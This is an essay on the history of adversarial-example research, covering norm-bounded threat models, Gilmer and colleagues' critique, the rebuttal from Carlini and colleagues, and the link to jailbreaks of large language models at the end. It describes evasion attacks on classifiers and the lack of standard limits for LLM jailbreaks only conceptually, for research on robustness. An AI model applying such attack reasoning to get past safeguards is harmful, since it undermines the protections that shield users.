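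The two groups also came to gradient attacks through different questions. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. They suspected that the nonlinearity made the detector robust. Biggio's group doubted this, because the attack suited linear classifiers, and used gradients to evade nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same approach to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable.

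Szegedy's group wanted to understand what deep networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, the group looked for the smallest changes that would alter a label and expected to see obvious changes to the object or its background.

Because both groups nevertheless used a distance between an original and an altered input, it was probably easy to mistake the distances one group measured for limits like those the other group set. Biggio and Roli say that deep-learning researchers also rediscovered older methods, including attacks using substitute models and iterated projected gradients.

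They still support using norms. They recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget, and they did this with L2 for the vision system of a humanoid robot. But they also describe limits on an attacker that a norm cannot express. For example, an attacker who can alter an object but not the scene behind it should have a budget of zero for every background pixel. In a passage on defences based on game theory, they warn that adversarial learning "is not a (board) game with well-defined rules", so real attackers may not have the goals a model assumes.

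### Which attackers need small changes?

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues directly addressed the question of rules. They sorted attackers by what they could submit to a system and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
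| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Innocent-sounding audio that gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | An image or object used to unlock a stolen phone |

The norm-bounded attacker in most papers on defences comes closest to the first row, the only one without a convincing example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept obvious changes. Making a change less visible often helps an attacker, but Gilmer and colleagues found no case in which it was essential. They exempted some older work from their criticism, including a paper on spam that gave a realistic reason for limiting the number of changes, an L0 bound.

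They then examined the examples that defence papers used to show why small perturbations mattered. The most common was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could likewise spray or cover the number plate instead of computing a subtle change to it.

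Attackers may not need to alter images at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model misclassifies one. Many defences make this easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered images. For example, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 4.8% after ordinary training and 12.7% after PGD training. An attacker would need to submit about 21 images on average to find a mistake after ordinary training, and about 8 after PGD training.

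Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with the others about this, and the paper includes the dissent. In Goodfellow's view, the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The perturbations from the fast gradient sign method make up a tiny part of the input space, but anyone with the gradient can find them. Whether a defence is worth its loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. In one comparison on ImageNet, the defence was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks of the stated kind.

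This seems a fair correction, since a system that faces many attackers should accept some extra mistakes on ordinary images. But the calculation still assumes that the attackers stay inside the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues showed why that assumption matters by attacking Mądry's MNIST network without limiting the size of the change. They altered only background pixels, which they defined as those more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle also fooled the network, usually within about six attempts, and required no knowledge of it.

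A norm ball big enough to contain these changes would also contain digits from other classes, so no increase in ε could extend the guarantee to such changes. The result is consistent with the claim that the network resists L-infinity changes of 0.3, but it is good evidence that we can infer little from that claim about an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable.

### The toy problem

Gilmer and colleagues wrote that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant norm-bounded examples as "a toy problem where evaluation would be easy", and had hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer's group said that defence papers had since presented it as a security problem. Goodfellow made the same point in a lecture that year, calling the norm ball the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient.

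The 2014 paper only partly supports this recollection, because Goodfellow and colleagues justified the maximum norm mainly by sensor precision and mentioned copied labels only in passing. Accounts from 2018 present the norm much more clearly as a convenient test for defences, but by then dozens of papers had used it that way.

Goodfellow called the outcome disappointing. The hope had been that something simple, perhaps Bayesian deep networks, would do well both inside the norm ball and on inputs that nobody could label automatically. Instead, the best results came from optimising the performance measure directly, and the resulting defences did not work outside the ball.

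Gilmer and colleagues recommended that researchers justify their work either by a realistic threat or by a reason other than security. They said that researchers writing about security should name at least one real system and explain what the attacker can submit, where the attacker starts, and why any loss of ordinary accuracy is acceptable. Those researchers should also check for results that make no sense, such as a defence that does better against a more powerful attacker. Gilmer and colleagues also suggested testing defences on kinds of alteration kept out of training, and dealing with simple attackers first. These tests would be easier to run than a search for the worst perturbation, but a defence could pass them and still fail against a determined attacker.

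### The case for a limited problem

Seven months later, Carlini and eight co-authors defended work on norm-bounded attacks but conceded that the threat model is "highly limited". The co-authors included Goodfellow, Papernot, Kurakin and Mądry, so the reply came from many of the people who had developed the attacks. They called the problem a "useful exercise" because a network that fails against small Lp perturbations will almost certainly also fail under more realistic threat models.

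The argument holds when a real attacker can make every change in the ball and others too. Someone who uploads image files usually can, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot adjust every pixel by a chosen amount, so a network could fail inside the ball and still resist that attacker. Even where the argument holds, it shows only that robustness in the ball is necessary for security, not how much effort it deserves compared with other necessary conditions.

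Carlini and colleagues also gave two reasons to study worst cases even when there is no real attacker. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, while a deliberate search may find one quickly. The other is to compare machines with people, who are far harder to fool with adversarial perturbations even on tasks where machines are more accurate. A norm ball works well for the comparison with people, as long as they would give every input in it the original label. It works less well for finding rare failures, because natural disturbances such as heavy fog can fall outside it.

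Carlini returned to the subject with different co-authors in *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), a paper mainly about large language models. It describes robustness to Lp-bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. RobustBench scores support this, since even the best CIFAR-10 network loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack at 8/255.

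Image researchers had a natural place to draw a limit because the correct answer depends on the image. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct answer, so it is not an interesting attack. Researchers therefore kept the altered image close to the original, using distance under a norm as a stand-in for visual similarity. A jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards, has no original to stay close to. The harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input looks like, so researchers almost always let the attacker use any input. As a result, they have no standard limit, like the 8/255 used for images, with which to compare defences.

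Rando and colleagues consider the objection that this is an improvement, because researchers have moved from a simplified problem to the real one. They accept that attacks on real systems can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, however, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the norm ball, and they ask each paper to state which purpose it serves. They argue that researchers who cannot make progress on such problems have little hope with broader ones. That warning is reasonable, but the history of the norm ball gives less reason to expect that progress on narrow problems will lead to progress on broader ones. Defences improved greatly against attacks inside the ball, but much of that improvement did not carry over to attacks outside it.
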